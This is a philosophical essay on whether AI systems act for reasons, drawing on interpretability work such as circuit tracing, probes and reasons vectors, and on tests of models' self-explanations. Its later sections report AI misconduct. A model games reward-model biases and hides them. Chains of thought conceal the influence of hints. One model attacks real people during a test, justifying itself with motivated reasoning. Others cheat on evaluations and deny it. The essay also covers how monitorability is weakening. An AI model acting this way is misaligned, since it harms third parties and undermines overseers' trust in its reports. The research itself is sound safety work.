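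The interpretative objection is strong against attributions and against software whose only goal is to produce scores. It is weaker against systems that adapt to the purpose a consideration serves, and weaker still against language models such as Gemma and Claude, whose steady preferences give an interpreter some recognisable concerns. A model can also answer why-questions about itself, but someone would have to check whether its answers are accurate.

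### What defenders can say in reply

Schmidt and colleagues base an argument on how well AI systems work and defend it against four objections. Baum and colleagues' paper suggests how such an argument could go. A system that works well responds, across a wide range of situations, to facts that really favour its recommendations, so its success isn't luck. If it treats those facts as a good adviser would, it seems fitting to call them its reasons.

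The wolf detector would have seemed to work well on pictures like those it was trained on, because snow was a reliable clue in them. But it was not responding to the features that make an animal a wolf. So success supports a claim about a system's reasons only if the system still succeeds when the usual clues no longer match the relevant facts, as in a picture of a wolf on grass.

In an interview, *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (Schmidt and Steffen, 2025), Schmidt mentions Helen Steward's view that human actions are exercises of two-way powers. Someone standing at an open fridge can reach for the apple juice or not, whereas a fragile glass just breaks when something strikes it. Schmidt concedes that current AI systems plausibly lack such powers. If only beings with two-way powers can act, and only actions have motivating reasons, then these systems have no motivating reasons. In her work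 with Baum, Schmidt avoids this conclusion by using "motivating reason" in an openly looser, functional sense. Someone who insists on the stricter sense could accept all the results of tests on altered applications and still deny that the software has reasons.

Graff agrees with Baum and colleagues that LIME's output is not itself a reasons explanation. Logins (2025), in *Explainable AI and the philosophy of reasons*, also treats explanation by reasons as a possible improvement on present methods, which suggests that those methods don't already provide it. They disagree about whether further work on a system's behaviour could turn an attribution into a reasons explanation, or whether a causal explanation is the most that anyone can get from it.

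### Justification without the system's reason

Herbert may not need the system's reason. Babic and colleagues argue that people can trust a system that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain how it works. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without a complete account of how it relieves pain. They trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that regulate medicines. Similarly, normative reasons, such as a fair distribution of benefits and harms, could justify how an algorithm allocates donated organs, whether or not the algorithm has motivating reasons.

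Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, report that people subject to a system's decisions ask why an outcome is right as well as how the system produced it. A description of the process doesn't answer the first question. *Artificial intelligence explainability* notes that attribution methods can show which features a model weighted heavily but don't offer good reasons for the decision. For example, the snow in the wolf pictures explains the label "wolf" but doesn't justify it.

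Babic and colleagues say that after-the-fact methods provide normative reasons at most. Even that may overstate what they provide, because an attribution identifies a feature, and someone else has to show that the feature counts in favour of the decision. If April's postcode gets a large negative number, Herbert learns that her score depends on it, but he has not learned of any reason not to hire her.

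Attributions can still help establish that a system is justified. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent algorithm that allocates organs fairly, except that it reduces the chance of a fair allocation by a tenth for anyone who drives a red sports car. They use the example to show that understanding a system doesn't always increase trust in it, but it also shows why it matters what a system responds to. Someone who looked only at the other factors, or only at patients who don't drive a red sports car, would think the algorithm was justified. Attributions for patients who do drive one could reveal that the car affects their allocation.

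Baum and colleagues describe a similar use in hiring. If the features that matter most to April's rank are her university, her hobbies and her postcode, Herbert may notice that they are all clues to her race. He can then check how the software ranks people with similar qualifications but different postcodes. For this purpose, he doesn't need to decide whether the postcode was the software's reason or only a cause, because an unjustified influence of either kind is enough to make him distrust the recommendation.

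### Whether reason-giving explanations lead to over-reliance

Explanations of any kind can encourage the false expectations and over-reliance that Graff fears from talk of reasons. Speith and Steffen (2025) discuss studies in which the mere presence of explanations increased people's trust in a system, even when the explanations gave no real insight into how it worked. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* cites research in which explanations made users more confident in a system's outputs without making their judgements more accurate. It adds that the benefit of an explanation depends largely on whether it helps people check that an output is correct.

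Herbert can easily check a claim that April has only two years' experience, but he can't check an attribution of +2 for Yale by looking at her CV. If he treats both as the software's reasons, he may trust them equally although he can verify only one.

These findings don't show that the word "reason" makes the problem worse. To test that, researchers could give two groups of recruiters the same recommendations and attributions, worded differently. One group would read that the score fell most when the program included the bribe, and the other that the software held the bribe against the applicant. The researchers would include some wrong recommendations and count how often each group followed them. The effect might depend on how good the reason sounds. "Because there was snow" could make people trust the wolf detector less, since they can see that snow is a bad reason, while a plausible reason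 could persuade them to accept a mistake.

Peters's argument suggests a more specific false expectation, that a machine will act consistently with the reason given for its earlier decision. People are often right to expect this of someone who gives a reason, and an explanation of a machine may lead them to expect it of the machine too. The researchers could also ask both groups to predict the software's decision about the next applicant whose parent paid a bribe. If the group that read about reasons made more confident but no more accurate predictions, that would support both Peters and Graff.

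How much checking is worthwhile also depends on the decision. In her interview with Steffen, Schmidt says that the standard for understanding a system's output rises with the stakes. Her example is a judge who sees a high risk score before choosing between a harsh and a mild sentence. Some of these systems give people of colour higher scores. A judge with only a list of attributions should ask for the scores of cases with the same offence but a different neighbourhood before accepting any item on the list as the system's reason.

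## Deciding whether internal features and circuits give the system's reason

Herbert can change April's application and see what happens to her score. An engineer with access to the network's internals can also trace the steps from application to score, and might find a pattern of activity that represents the chance that she will soon leave. Finding it would be better evidence that the software took this risk into account than any attribution would be. Whether it would also show that the risk was the software's reason depends on how the pattern connects to the rest of the network.

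### How researchers find features

A linear probe, like the one Gilg and colleagues fitted to Gemma's preferences, can find only what researchers already thought to look for, and they need examples with known answers to train it. Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder without choosing what to look for or having such examples. It is a small second network that learns to turn each of a model's internal states into a very long list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then reconstruct the state from that list. Each position on the list is a feature, and people label it by looking at the texts that make it active.

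Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the best-known example, which Anthropic built in 2024 for its model Claude 3 Sonnet. This example had 34 million features, of which only about 100 were active at a time. One was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge and for pictures of it. When the researchers turned that feature up, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively.

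They therefore had evidence both of what makes the feature active and of what it does to the model's behaviour. Neither is enough alone to show what a feature represents. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, and a feature that makes a model flatter its users needn't represent flattery, because people can flatter someone without thinking of flattery. Chalmers's clearest case of combining the two is a network that learned to play the board game Othello. Researchers used probes on its internal state to find which squares held black or white tiles. When they changed that state to represent a white tile instead of a black one, the network chose moves that suited the altered board.

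### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have looked for a rhyme only at the last word, or it might have picked "rabbit" first and written the line to end with it.

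To find out, they used a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. They trained 30 million features to do the work of the model's ordinary neurons, which gave them a substitute whose steps people can label. The substitute is imperfect. In tests on a smaller model, it chose the same next word as the original only about half the time. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add whatever the features missed back in as an unexplained error. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one:

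contribution of s to t = (activity of s) × (weight of the connection from s to t)

For example, if a feature for a rhyme has an activity of 2 and its connection to a "rabbit" feature has a weight of 0.5, the rhyme feature adds 1 to the "rabbit" feature's input. An attribution graph maps all these contributions, and a circuit is a chain of features within the graph. A full graph can have millions of connections, so a program removes about nine-tenths of its nodes, which reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about a fifth. The researchers then sort the remaining nodes into labelled groups by hand.

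In the graph for "rabbit", the important activity came at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The sound of "grab it" activated features for that rhyme, and these activated features for two possible last words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also contributed to "like", which comes before "rabbit" in the second line, by activating features that normally precede comparisons.

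The graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also added a "green" feature from another poem at different points, and it affected the last word only when they added it at the line break. They then added the "rabbit" or "green" features while Claude completed 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line with the matching word 70 per cent of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", adding "green" changed Claude's next line from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

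The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. The graphs also don't show why the model moves information from one word to another.

The causes of the word "like" might include the carrot, the sound of "grab it" and the request for a couplet. The circuit shows their order, in which the sound suggested "rabbit" and "like" was a way of getting to that word. The circuit also helps to rule out a deviant cause. Any fright might have loosened the climber's grip, but adding the "green" feature produced a sensible line that ended in "green", so the effect depended on what the feature stands for.

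### Three findings that people might call a reason

Suppose an engineer finds a feature in the ranking software that represents "this applicant will leave soon", and that turning it down raises April's rank. She has shown that the software represents the consideration and that this representation affects the output. This is more than an attribution shows, but it does not yet meet any of the four standards. Quinn's man also represents that a radio is off, and this causes him to turn it on. To show that the software treats early departure as a reason, the engineer would need to find that the feature loses its influence when it should, for example when the post lasts only six months.

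She might also find that the feature works through another state that represents a goal, such as keeping the post filled. If early departure stops mattering when she turns down the goal state, but the software still predicts that April will leave, the two states work together as Davidson's pro-attitude and belief do. The software would then have passed part of the test for treating a consideration as a reason, because the consideration would matter only as long as it served the goal. If the second state were instead an evaluation of the option, like Gemma's preference vector, the finding would fit the standard that the consideration must make the action look good.

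The finding about the poem comes close to the kind that involves a goal, since Claude wrote "like" as a means to ending the line with "rabbit". When the researchers changed the planned ending, Claude wrote a line that led to the new one. This counts against the objection, which a sceptic could draw from the fact that language models learn by predicting text, that the "rabbit" features only forecast how the line will end. Velleman describes desire as treating something as to be made true, and this fits the state better than his description of belief does.

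The most demanding finding would be a feature that represents early departure as counting against ranking April highly. Such a feature would meet Singh's version of the requirement if it also helped to produce the rank. It isn't enough for a feature for early departure and one for a low rank to be active together. As Chalmers points out, if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

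People still see something in favour of an option when they reject it, and an engineer could use this fact to look for such a feature. The feature should stay active when April's experience outweighs the risk that she will leave, and fade when something undercuts that risk, such as a contract that commits her to five years. The same pattern should hold for other considerations and actions. None of the studies in this section looked for such a feature. Anyone whose standard is whether the system treats a consideration as a reason doesn't need one.

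### A log of beliefs and goals

Chalmers wants researchers to explain AI systems by their propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. He proposes "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the record might show the goal of winning, then the judgement that a certain queen move has a 0.8 probability of winning, then the goal of making that move. An extended version would also log reasons, by linking each attitude to the earlier ones that played a substantial part in forming it.

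A causal link between two beliefs is too weak for a reasons explanation, because one belief can cause another through a freak event in the brain, without any inference. A log of reasons would also have to record whether the link would break if something undercut the first belief.

Chalmers acknowledges that researchers have to train a separate probe for each proposition, and that they need to know whether the proposition is true in each training example. That is easy for the squares of an Othello board but much harder for realistic cases, and he sees no obvious way to do it for goals. Sparse autoencoders, he adds, find things that nobody thought to look for, but mostly single concepts, without the propositions they belong to or the system's attitude to those propositions.

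The facts that researchers locate can also be fragile. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its output advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it didn't complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with the tower's name. Nobody has a complete theory of what gives an internal state its content, either. On the most popular theories, content depends partly on the system's surroundings, so a full description of the network would not be enough to work it out.

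Some newer work addresses the gap between concepts and propositions. Chalmers describes probes that find names and countries in a model's internal states, then find which name the model has bound to which country. This recovers statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". A similar method might one day recover "early departure counts against this applicant", but it would be harder to verify. Researchers can check where Greg lives in the story they gave the model, but they have no record to check against for what the model takes to count against an applicant.

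### Giving each neuron a vector of reasons

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, offer their method as a first step towards Chalmers's programme. They run a network on a set of sample cases and record how active a neuron is in each. This list of activities is the neuron's reasons vector, r. To measure how strongly the neuron supports a proposition A, they give each case w a starting probability b(w) and update it:

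new b(w) = e^r(w) × b(w) / (the sum of e^r(v) × b(v) over all cases v)

The strength is then half the logarithm of the change in the odds of A:

strength = ½ × log (odds of A after the update / odds of A before it)

Suppose an engineer tests one neuron on four past employees. Its activity was 2 and 1 for the two who left within a year, and 0 for each of the two who stayed. If each case starts with a probability of ¼, the odds that an employee left early are 1 to 1. The update weights each case by e raised to the neuron's activity, which gives e² ≈ 7.39, e¹ ≈ 2.72, 1 and 1, so the odds become 10.11 to 2, or about 5.05. The neuron therefore supports "this person left early" with a strength of ½ × log 5.05 ≈ 0.81. A negative strength would mean that the neuron counts against the proposition. One neuron can support many propositions to different degrees. To interpret a group of neurons, the engineer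 adds their vectors.

Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the method on a network that reads handwritten digits. For each digit, they picked the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against it, showed the network a picture of that digit, and pushed those neurons' activity in the opposite direction. For every digit except 1, the network always stopped giving the right answer. Getting it to name a particular wrong digit was harder and worked about 60 per cent of the time for seven of the ten digits.

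They also tested a small language model that judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. They reversed 97.9 per cent of the model's correct "positive" judgements by changing the five neurons that most strongly supported "positive" and the five that counted most strongly against it. Similar changes reversed 98.6 per cent of its correct "negative" judgements.

The interventions show that these neurons affect the output, but "reason" here means evidence for a proposition. Hornischer and Leitgeb say they are concerned with reasons for belief. Even then, the definition doesn't require the network to take anything as evidence. A thermometer's daily readings also form a reasons vector, and they would strongly support "it is a hot day".

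An engineer could choose a proposition about an action, such as "this applicant should get a low rank". Someone who thinks a reason to act is just evidence that one ought to act might then call the result a reason for action. But the normative judgments would come from the engineer, who would have to say which of the sample applicants should get a low rank. The method doesn't show that anything in the software treats early departure as counting against April. It adds measurement to the simplest finding, that a state carries information about a consideration and drives the output.

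### Looking for the goal

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) searched for goals directly. They gave the coding model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B lists of two to four small tasks to program in order, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They looked at its attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, and found 122 whose combined output represented the next task. Three steps before the model began writing the code for a task, the researchers could turn this output into a correct description of the task more than 90 per cent of the time.

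They then copied the output from a model that was writing Python into one that was writing C++. The second model carried out the copied task in C++ up to 96 per cent of the time. The state therefore represents what to do but not how to do it, as a goal should.

Removing it had less effect. The model still did its next task fairly well when the researchers stopped the 122 heads from reading the instructions, and its performance dropped sharply only when they blocked 250 heads. Even so, this is a better result than the one for Gemma, whose choices hardly changed without its preference vector.

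Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the instructions, compares them with the code it has written so far, and works out what is left, so it doesn't seem to carry its goal in memory. When they changed what the heads picked up from the instructions halfway through a task, the model switched to another task. A model's goal may therefore last through a long job only while the model can still read the text that states it.

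These goals came from the prompt, but people's goals can also come from someone else, as a courier's come from her employer. The more important limitation is that the experiment found the goal but not a consideration that matters because of it. Studies of goal-directedness in agents that move around come closer to finding both. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes on a language model that was crossing a grid towards a target. The probes found a rough map of the model's position and the target's in its internal states, and the model's moves mostly agreed with this map. If changing the target's position on the map also changed the moves, that would be good evidence that the model turned left because the target was on the left.

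### An objective left by training

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model whose goal came from training rather than a prompt. Samuel Marks and others had trained it to seek high scores from reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. Its training data included fictional research about reward models' biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Its trainers rewarded it for exploiting some of these biases but not others, and it came to exploit the unrewarded ones too. For example, it would write a poem and then add a rhyme about the poem. The trainers also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so asking it about them was of little use.

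Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that, in ordinary text, was active almost only in passages about this fictional research. But in conversations between a user and the assistant, it was active regardless of the topic. All 100 short conversations they tried activated it, but only one of the same 100 texts did without the conversational format.

In the graph for the extra rhyme, this feature and several related ones combined with features for poetry to activate features for adding something to a finished text. Turning down the bias features reduced the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48 to 12 per cent. In another test, a user asked about top law schools, and the model ended its list with unrelated advice. Out of 50 samples, it mentioned calling the emergency number 9-1-1 in 42 per cent and encouraged the user to vote in 56 per cent. With the bias features turned down, these figures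 fell to 6 and 0 per cent.

The chocolate bias worked differently. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "chocolate", but most of the push towards it came from features for recipes and herbs that bypassed the bias features. Its trainers had rewarded it for recommending chocolate, and it seems to have formed a habit of doing so. The bias features still had some influence, since the answer changed to "vegetables" when the researchers turned those features down.

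So "because reward models like it" is a much better explanation of the extra rhyme than of the chocolate, although the same reward models favor both. An auditor who saw only the answers couldn't have known this.

Of these studies' findings, this comes closest to a goal that makes a consideration favour an action. On the most favourable reading, the constantly active features represent the goal of pleasing reward models, and the user's request for a poem is the consideration that favours adding an extra rhyme. But the main feature is also active for documents that merely describe reward models' biases, so it may represent only the information that reward models like such rhymes. Chalmers stresses that this difference matters, since a system that believes a group is often denied loans is very different from one whose goal is for that to happen.

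To separate the two, researchers could adapt the method Højmark and colleagues used on o3. They could train one copy of the model on documents that say reward models give higher scores for the extra rhyme, and another on documents that say they give lower scores for it. If the bias features were equally active in both copies but only the first copy added the rhyme, a separate state would have to represent how reward models score it, and the bias features would look more like the goal.

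### How well the tools work when nobody knows the answer

Unlike Lindsey and colleagues, the auditors that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested in *AuditBench* did not know what they were looking for. The researchers trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation, and to avoid admitting it. A language model acting as the auditor then questioned each one and made ten guesses. Using only ordinary conversation, it found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of its attempts. The best extra tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58 per cent.

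Tools that read or alter internal states helped with the easiest models, where they raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. With the models that had the strongest training against confessing, they made the investigator slightly worse. Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. For one model that opposed AI regulation, they raised successful attempts from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, because features for AI governance gave the investigator a topic to ask about. Two prompting tools did better on that model, with 15 in 16.

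Success in these tests means naming what a model does, which is easier than finding out why. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, set a task closer to finding reasons. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. An investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and had to predict its other decisions.

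When the models gave no explanation or a false one, methods based on gradients improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. A gradient measures how much the output would change if part of the input changed slightly, so these methods are closely related to feature attributions. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests that this is because the gradient scores depended on which facts decided the output, while the other tools mostly reflected which facts were in the input and their values. A feature for a car's colour can be active because the prompt mentions the colour, even if the colour doesn't affect the model's decision.

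Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) report in *How to train your model organism* that training a model narrowly to follow a hidden rule can damage its other abilities. They retrained 80 of these small models with a gentler method. One tool, which reads a middle layer as if it were the last, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Poor results on damaged test models may therefore understate what such tools can do with ordinary models.

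For now, an auditor who finds no sign of a consideration inside a model has learned little. Lindsey and colleagues say their method would quite probably miss an important step. An auditor who does find a feature should treat it as a hypothesis and test it by changing both the feature and the situation it represents.

### Only causes

In an example from Cappelen and Dever, a bank turns down Lucie's mortgage application. She points to a neuron in the middle of the bank's network whose output is 13,483 and asks what that has to do with her creditworthiness. The bank answers that the output means nothing by itself, and that only the network as a whole assesses her. A sceptic could say the same about every finding in this section. At a fine enough level of description, a "rabbit" feature is a sum of products, and so is everything it affects. On this view, the engineer has found more causes and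 given some of them suggestive names.

The usual reply is that the same is true of brains, yet Mary still has her reason for going to London. Chalmers accepts that one could in principle predict everything an AI system does without mentioning its beliefs or goals. But he thinks such an account would be hard for people to follow, would not explain why the system acted, and would miss generalisations.

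Sen Sharma and colleagues' experiment provides an example of such a generalisation. The same internal state led to one sequence of symbols in Python and a different one in C++. Describing the arithmetic would require setting out two long calculations, while "it is about to check for palindromes" applies to both cases and also lets us predict what would happen in a third language.

The reply defeats the objection but doesn't show that any AI system has reasons. People knew that they acted for reasons long before anyone studied neurons, so they didn't need to find reasons in the brain first. With AI systems, researchers hope to learn from the mechanism, among other things, whether there are any reasons at all. At the finest level, a thermostat and the planner at the depot gate both contain only causes, but they differ in how their parts are organised and in what would change their behaviour.

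A sceptic may argue that brains have something that no arrangement of causes in a machine could produce, such as consciousness. That may be right, but the argument would then have to be about consciousness, and the fact that a network consists of arithmetic would not strengthen it.

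## Checking the reasons a model states for itself

Suppose Herbert's company replaces its ranking software with a language model that writes a short note on each applicant. The note on April reads, "I left her out of the top three. People with her strengths tend to leave within a year, and that counts against her for this post." The clause "that counts against her for this post" expresses the kind of judgement that the strictest standard for acting on a reason requires, and an engineer could spend months looking for anything so explicit inside a network.

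The wording is weak evidence, though, because a model trained on thousands of recruiters' notes could write that sentence whatever determined April's rank. The note gives the model's reason only if early departure affected the rank in the way a reason should. The model must also have written the sentence because early departure had that effect. Otherwise the note is right by luck, and Herbert can't rely on the next one.

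### What a model can report about itself

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's account of its own answer is never a report of how it got there. When a user asks why it gave an answer, the model runs again and predicts more text. Sarkar calls the result an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it seems to describe. His example is the New York lawyers who cited court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and its answer was yes.

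Sarkar's argument supports a weaker claim than the one in his title. He expects an explanation to draw on things like training data, weights or activations, but by that standard Mary can't explain her trip to London either, since she knows nothing about her neurons. He also doubts that a model has access to what happened when it answered. But while a model writes an explanation, it can draw on the internal states it computed for the earlier words, including the states that produced the answer. Experiments are needed to find out whether it uses them to give an accurate report.

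The reasons a model states sometimes don't match how it reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. Its circuits worked out the rough size of the sum and its last digit separately, then combined them. When the researchers asked how it got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is how people usually explain addition.

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so this reasoning can help cause the answer, unlike an explanation given afterwards. It can still be misleading. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, a user asked Claude for 5 times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and said they had got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, so the answer was 4, but it had found the 0.8 by working backwards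 from the user's answer.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes the steps a model took from what influenced its answer. Claude's account of the addition was wrong about the steps. Its working for the cosine also left out the influence of the user's guess, which is a bigger problem than a mistake about the steps for someone who wants to know the model's reason.

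### Planting a consideration

The standard test for hidden influences has three steps.

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with one consideration added that points to a different answer.
3. If the answer changes to the one that the addition favours, check whether the model's reasoning or explanation acknowledges the influence.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) defines success in terms of a monitor, which is a person or another model that reads the reasoning for evidence that the change to the input influenced the response. Researchers have added many kinds of consideration to the input. The tests in *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) include hints about the answers to science questions, remembered details about a user that could sway the model's advice, and suggestions that push it towards a wrong moral verdict.

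Herbert could run a version of this himself. Suppose he takes 200 applicants whom the model has shortlisted and adds a line to each file saying that the head of department would rather not hire this person. The model now drops 60. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, he also reruns the original files, and the model drops 10. The added line therefore accounts for about 50 of the 60. If the model's notes mention the line's influence in 20 cases, the disclosure rate is at most 20/50, or 40 per cent.

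In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published an early study of this problem, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. *Learning to Be Monitored* cites it and a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues for the finding that a hint can change a model's answer without the model acknowledging the hint in its reasoning.

The reasons the model gives may be true even if its disclosure rate is low. The model may have counted both April's likely departure and the department head's wishes against her, and mentioned only the first. But if it would have shortlisted her without the added line, the note misleads Herbert about what made the difference. Herbert also has to read the notes carefully, because a note that mentions the line can still be false. For example, "I have disregarded the department head's view" is false if the model dropped the applicant because of that view.

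Planting a consideration shows what a model leaves out, but to find out whether the model made up the reason it gave, Herbert has to remove that reason. He could add a contract to April's file that commits her to staying for five years. If the model still ranks her low and its note now cites her lack of management training, the risk of her leaving early probably didn't decide her rank. The stated reason could still be real, though, if the model had two reasons and either was enough to rank her low. In that case, her rank should improve when Herbert removes both.

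Training may make models more forthcoming. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that made models' written reasoning a better guide to their safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. The method uses no feedback from a monitor, so models don't learn to evade a particular monitor.

Other developments make the written reasoning less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models better at predicting text also reason better without writing anything down, and that training by reward can make models better at controlling what they write. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that models it tested before release are becoming harder to monitor in several ways. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill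 and colleagues, 2026) reports that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than the institute expected. So if a consideration is missing from a model's written reasoning, that is weaker evidence than it used to be that the model didn't act on it.

### Judging one thing and doing another

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at UK AISI, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. They added more and more information showing that the target was a real person, then either let the model continue or asked it whether continuing would cause harm. With enough information, the model usually answered that continuing would harm a real person. But when they let it continue, it went ahead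 just as often as it had with less information.

Six of the seven models compared showed a gap of this kind, but for three of them the gap was slight at most when the researchers asked only whether the person was real. A model's apparent judgment therefore depends partly on how someone asks about it.

People also act against their own judgement. Someone who takes another drink while convinced that they shouldn't shows weakness of will, and their judgement is real even though they don't act on it. People also confabulate, sincerely giving explanations they have made up. Participants did this when they explained why they had picked a face they had rejected. McAninch's Robert, who puts off his check-up out of fear and tells himself that he is busy, does something similar.

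Mythos 5's direct answers make it look weak-willed, but its reasoning during the task looks more like Robert's. It often concluded that its target was simulated, based on signs that fitted a real person equally well. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this motivated reasoning and suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish a task. They present this explanation as a hypothesis because they lacked detailed information about the models' training.

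### Overridden, or never at work?

A judgement that someone overrides still has some influence on what they do. For example, a person who drinks despite judging that they shouldn't may hesitate, pour a smaller glass, or stop if the wine turns out to be bad. There are no such effects if the judgement played no part in motivating them, however sincerely they state it.

Suppose the model tells Herbert that a career break to look after children shouldn't count against an applicant, yet it keeps ranking people with such breaks lower. It may be trying to ignore the break but giving a lot of weight to recent experience, which these applicants tend to lack. To check, Herbert can compare applicants whose experience is equally recent. If the break now makes no difference, the model's stated judgement may be influencing its rankings, with the weight on recent experience explaining the earlier ones.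 If the model still ranks these applicants lower, even when little else could affect the ranking, the judgement probably isn't influencing its rankings.

The evidence on Mythos 5 is less clear. Its behaviour did not change as the evidence of harm grew, which suggests that the judgement it gave in answer to questions played no part during the task. But it went ahead in every run, even with the most information, so a concern about harm too weak to change the outcome would not have shown up. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it went ahead in only 3 of 25 runs, though this may have been because of the instruction and not any concern about harm.

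The model may also have made no judgement until someone asked for one. A person can vacuum at six in the morning without thinking of the neighbours, and admit at once, if asked, that the noise will wake them. This is thoughtlessness rather than weakness of will or confabulation. Some of the evidence fits this explanation, since models explicitly considered real-world harm in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs where they went ahead, depending on the model.

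Researchers could test whether thoughtlessness is the whole problem by asking the question in the middle of the task and leaving the answer where the model can read it. Another UK AISI study gives some reason to doubt that making the model think about harm at the right moment would be enough. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the institute ran five leading models 475 times each and that all five cheated in some runs. Some models reasoned about whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. When the researchers asked about it afterwards, the models described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

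### Reasons as commitments

All these tests assume that a stated reason is a report that can be checked against what produced the action. The philosopher Robert Brandom instead treats giving reasons as part of a practice he calls "the game of giving and asking for reasons." On his view, someone who makes a claim is committed to whatever follows from it and must defend or withdraw the claim if challenged. A follower of his could say that early departure is the model's reason if the model accepts what follows from it and defends it when challenged, whatever inner process led to the note.

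In *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, Marchettoni (2025) uses Brandom's theory to argue that an AI system can belong among those who give reasons if it can take part in giving and asking for them. On this view, the extreme complexity of neural networks doesn't exclude AI systems, just as the complexity of brains doesn't exclude people. Language models can already do many of the things this requires. For example, Herbert can ask the model why early departure matters for this post, object that the last two managers stayed for a decade, and get a relevant reply.

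Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that such replies are "neither owned as commitments nor guided by reasons". He thinks an agent can be committed to something only if it has states that mean something to the agent itself and can regard its actions as its own. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model's sentences, because the model has learned statistical patterns in text and produces each word by sampling from a probability distribution. He doesn't count the resulting random variation in its answers as choice.

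Keshet is right about randomness, but the rest of his argument has gaps. His claim that models don't sample during training is true of the stage in which they learn to predict text, but not of training by reward. He replies to functional accounts of the mind that the right organisation doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it, but defenders of those accounts dispute exactly that. Finally, his conclusion is about moral responsibility, and an ape may act for a reason without being morally responsible.

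A more troubling example is a model that writes in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another defends breaking them. Keshet says the model can't reconcile the two. Herbert can test that by showing the model both statements and asking which it stands by. Withdrawing or qualifying one of them isn't enough to pass, because some models back down whenever a user pushes, so Herbert should also raise bad objections. If the model gives up its claim about early departure as readily when he objects that April's name has five letters as it does when he raises a good objection, it isn't defending the claim.

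A speaker may stand by a claim under good questioning and still fail to act on it. Following the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) holds in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* that people can remain committed to something they fail to do if they accept criticism and are prepared to try to do better. So Mythos 5's behaviour doesn't by itself show that it had no commitment to avoiding harm. But an apology is only more text, so an observer also needs to see later behaviour change.

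Fleig-Goldstein proposes a test that doesn't depend on what a system says about itself. If a system is committed to an aim, it should keep serving that aim as well as it can when its limits change. For example, if a model committed to checking applicants' qualifications can suddenly read only half of each file, it should look for the certificates first. If it stops checking, or reads the first half of every file as before, checking was more like a habit than a commitment.

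The Brandomian view explains why it is worth arguing with a model about its reasons, but we still need to ask what the model acted on. Suppose the department head's wishes decided April's rank, and the model then defends the decision convincingly by citing early departure. The model has offered that reason and can be held to it, but April could fairly complain that it isn't why she missed the shortlist.

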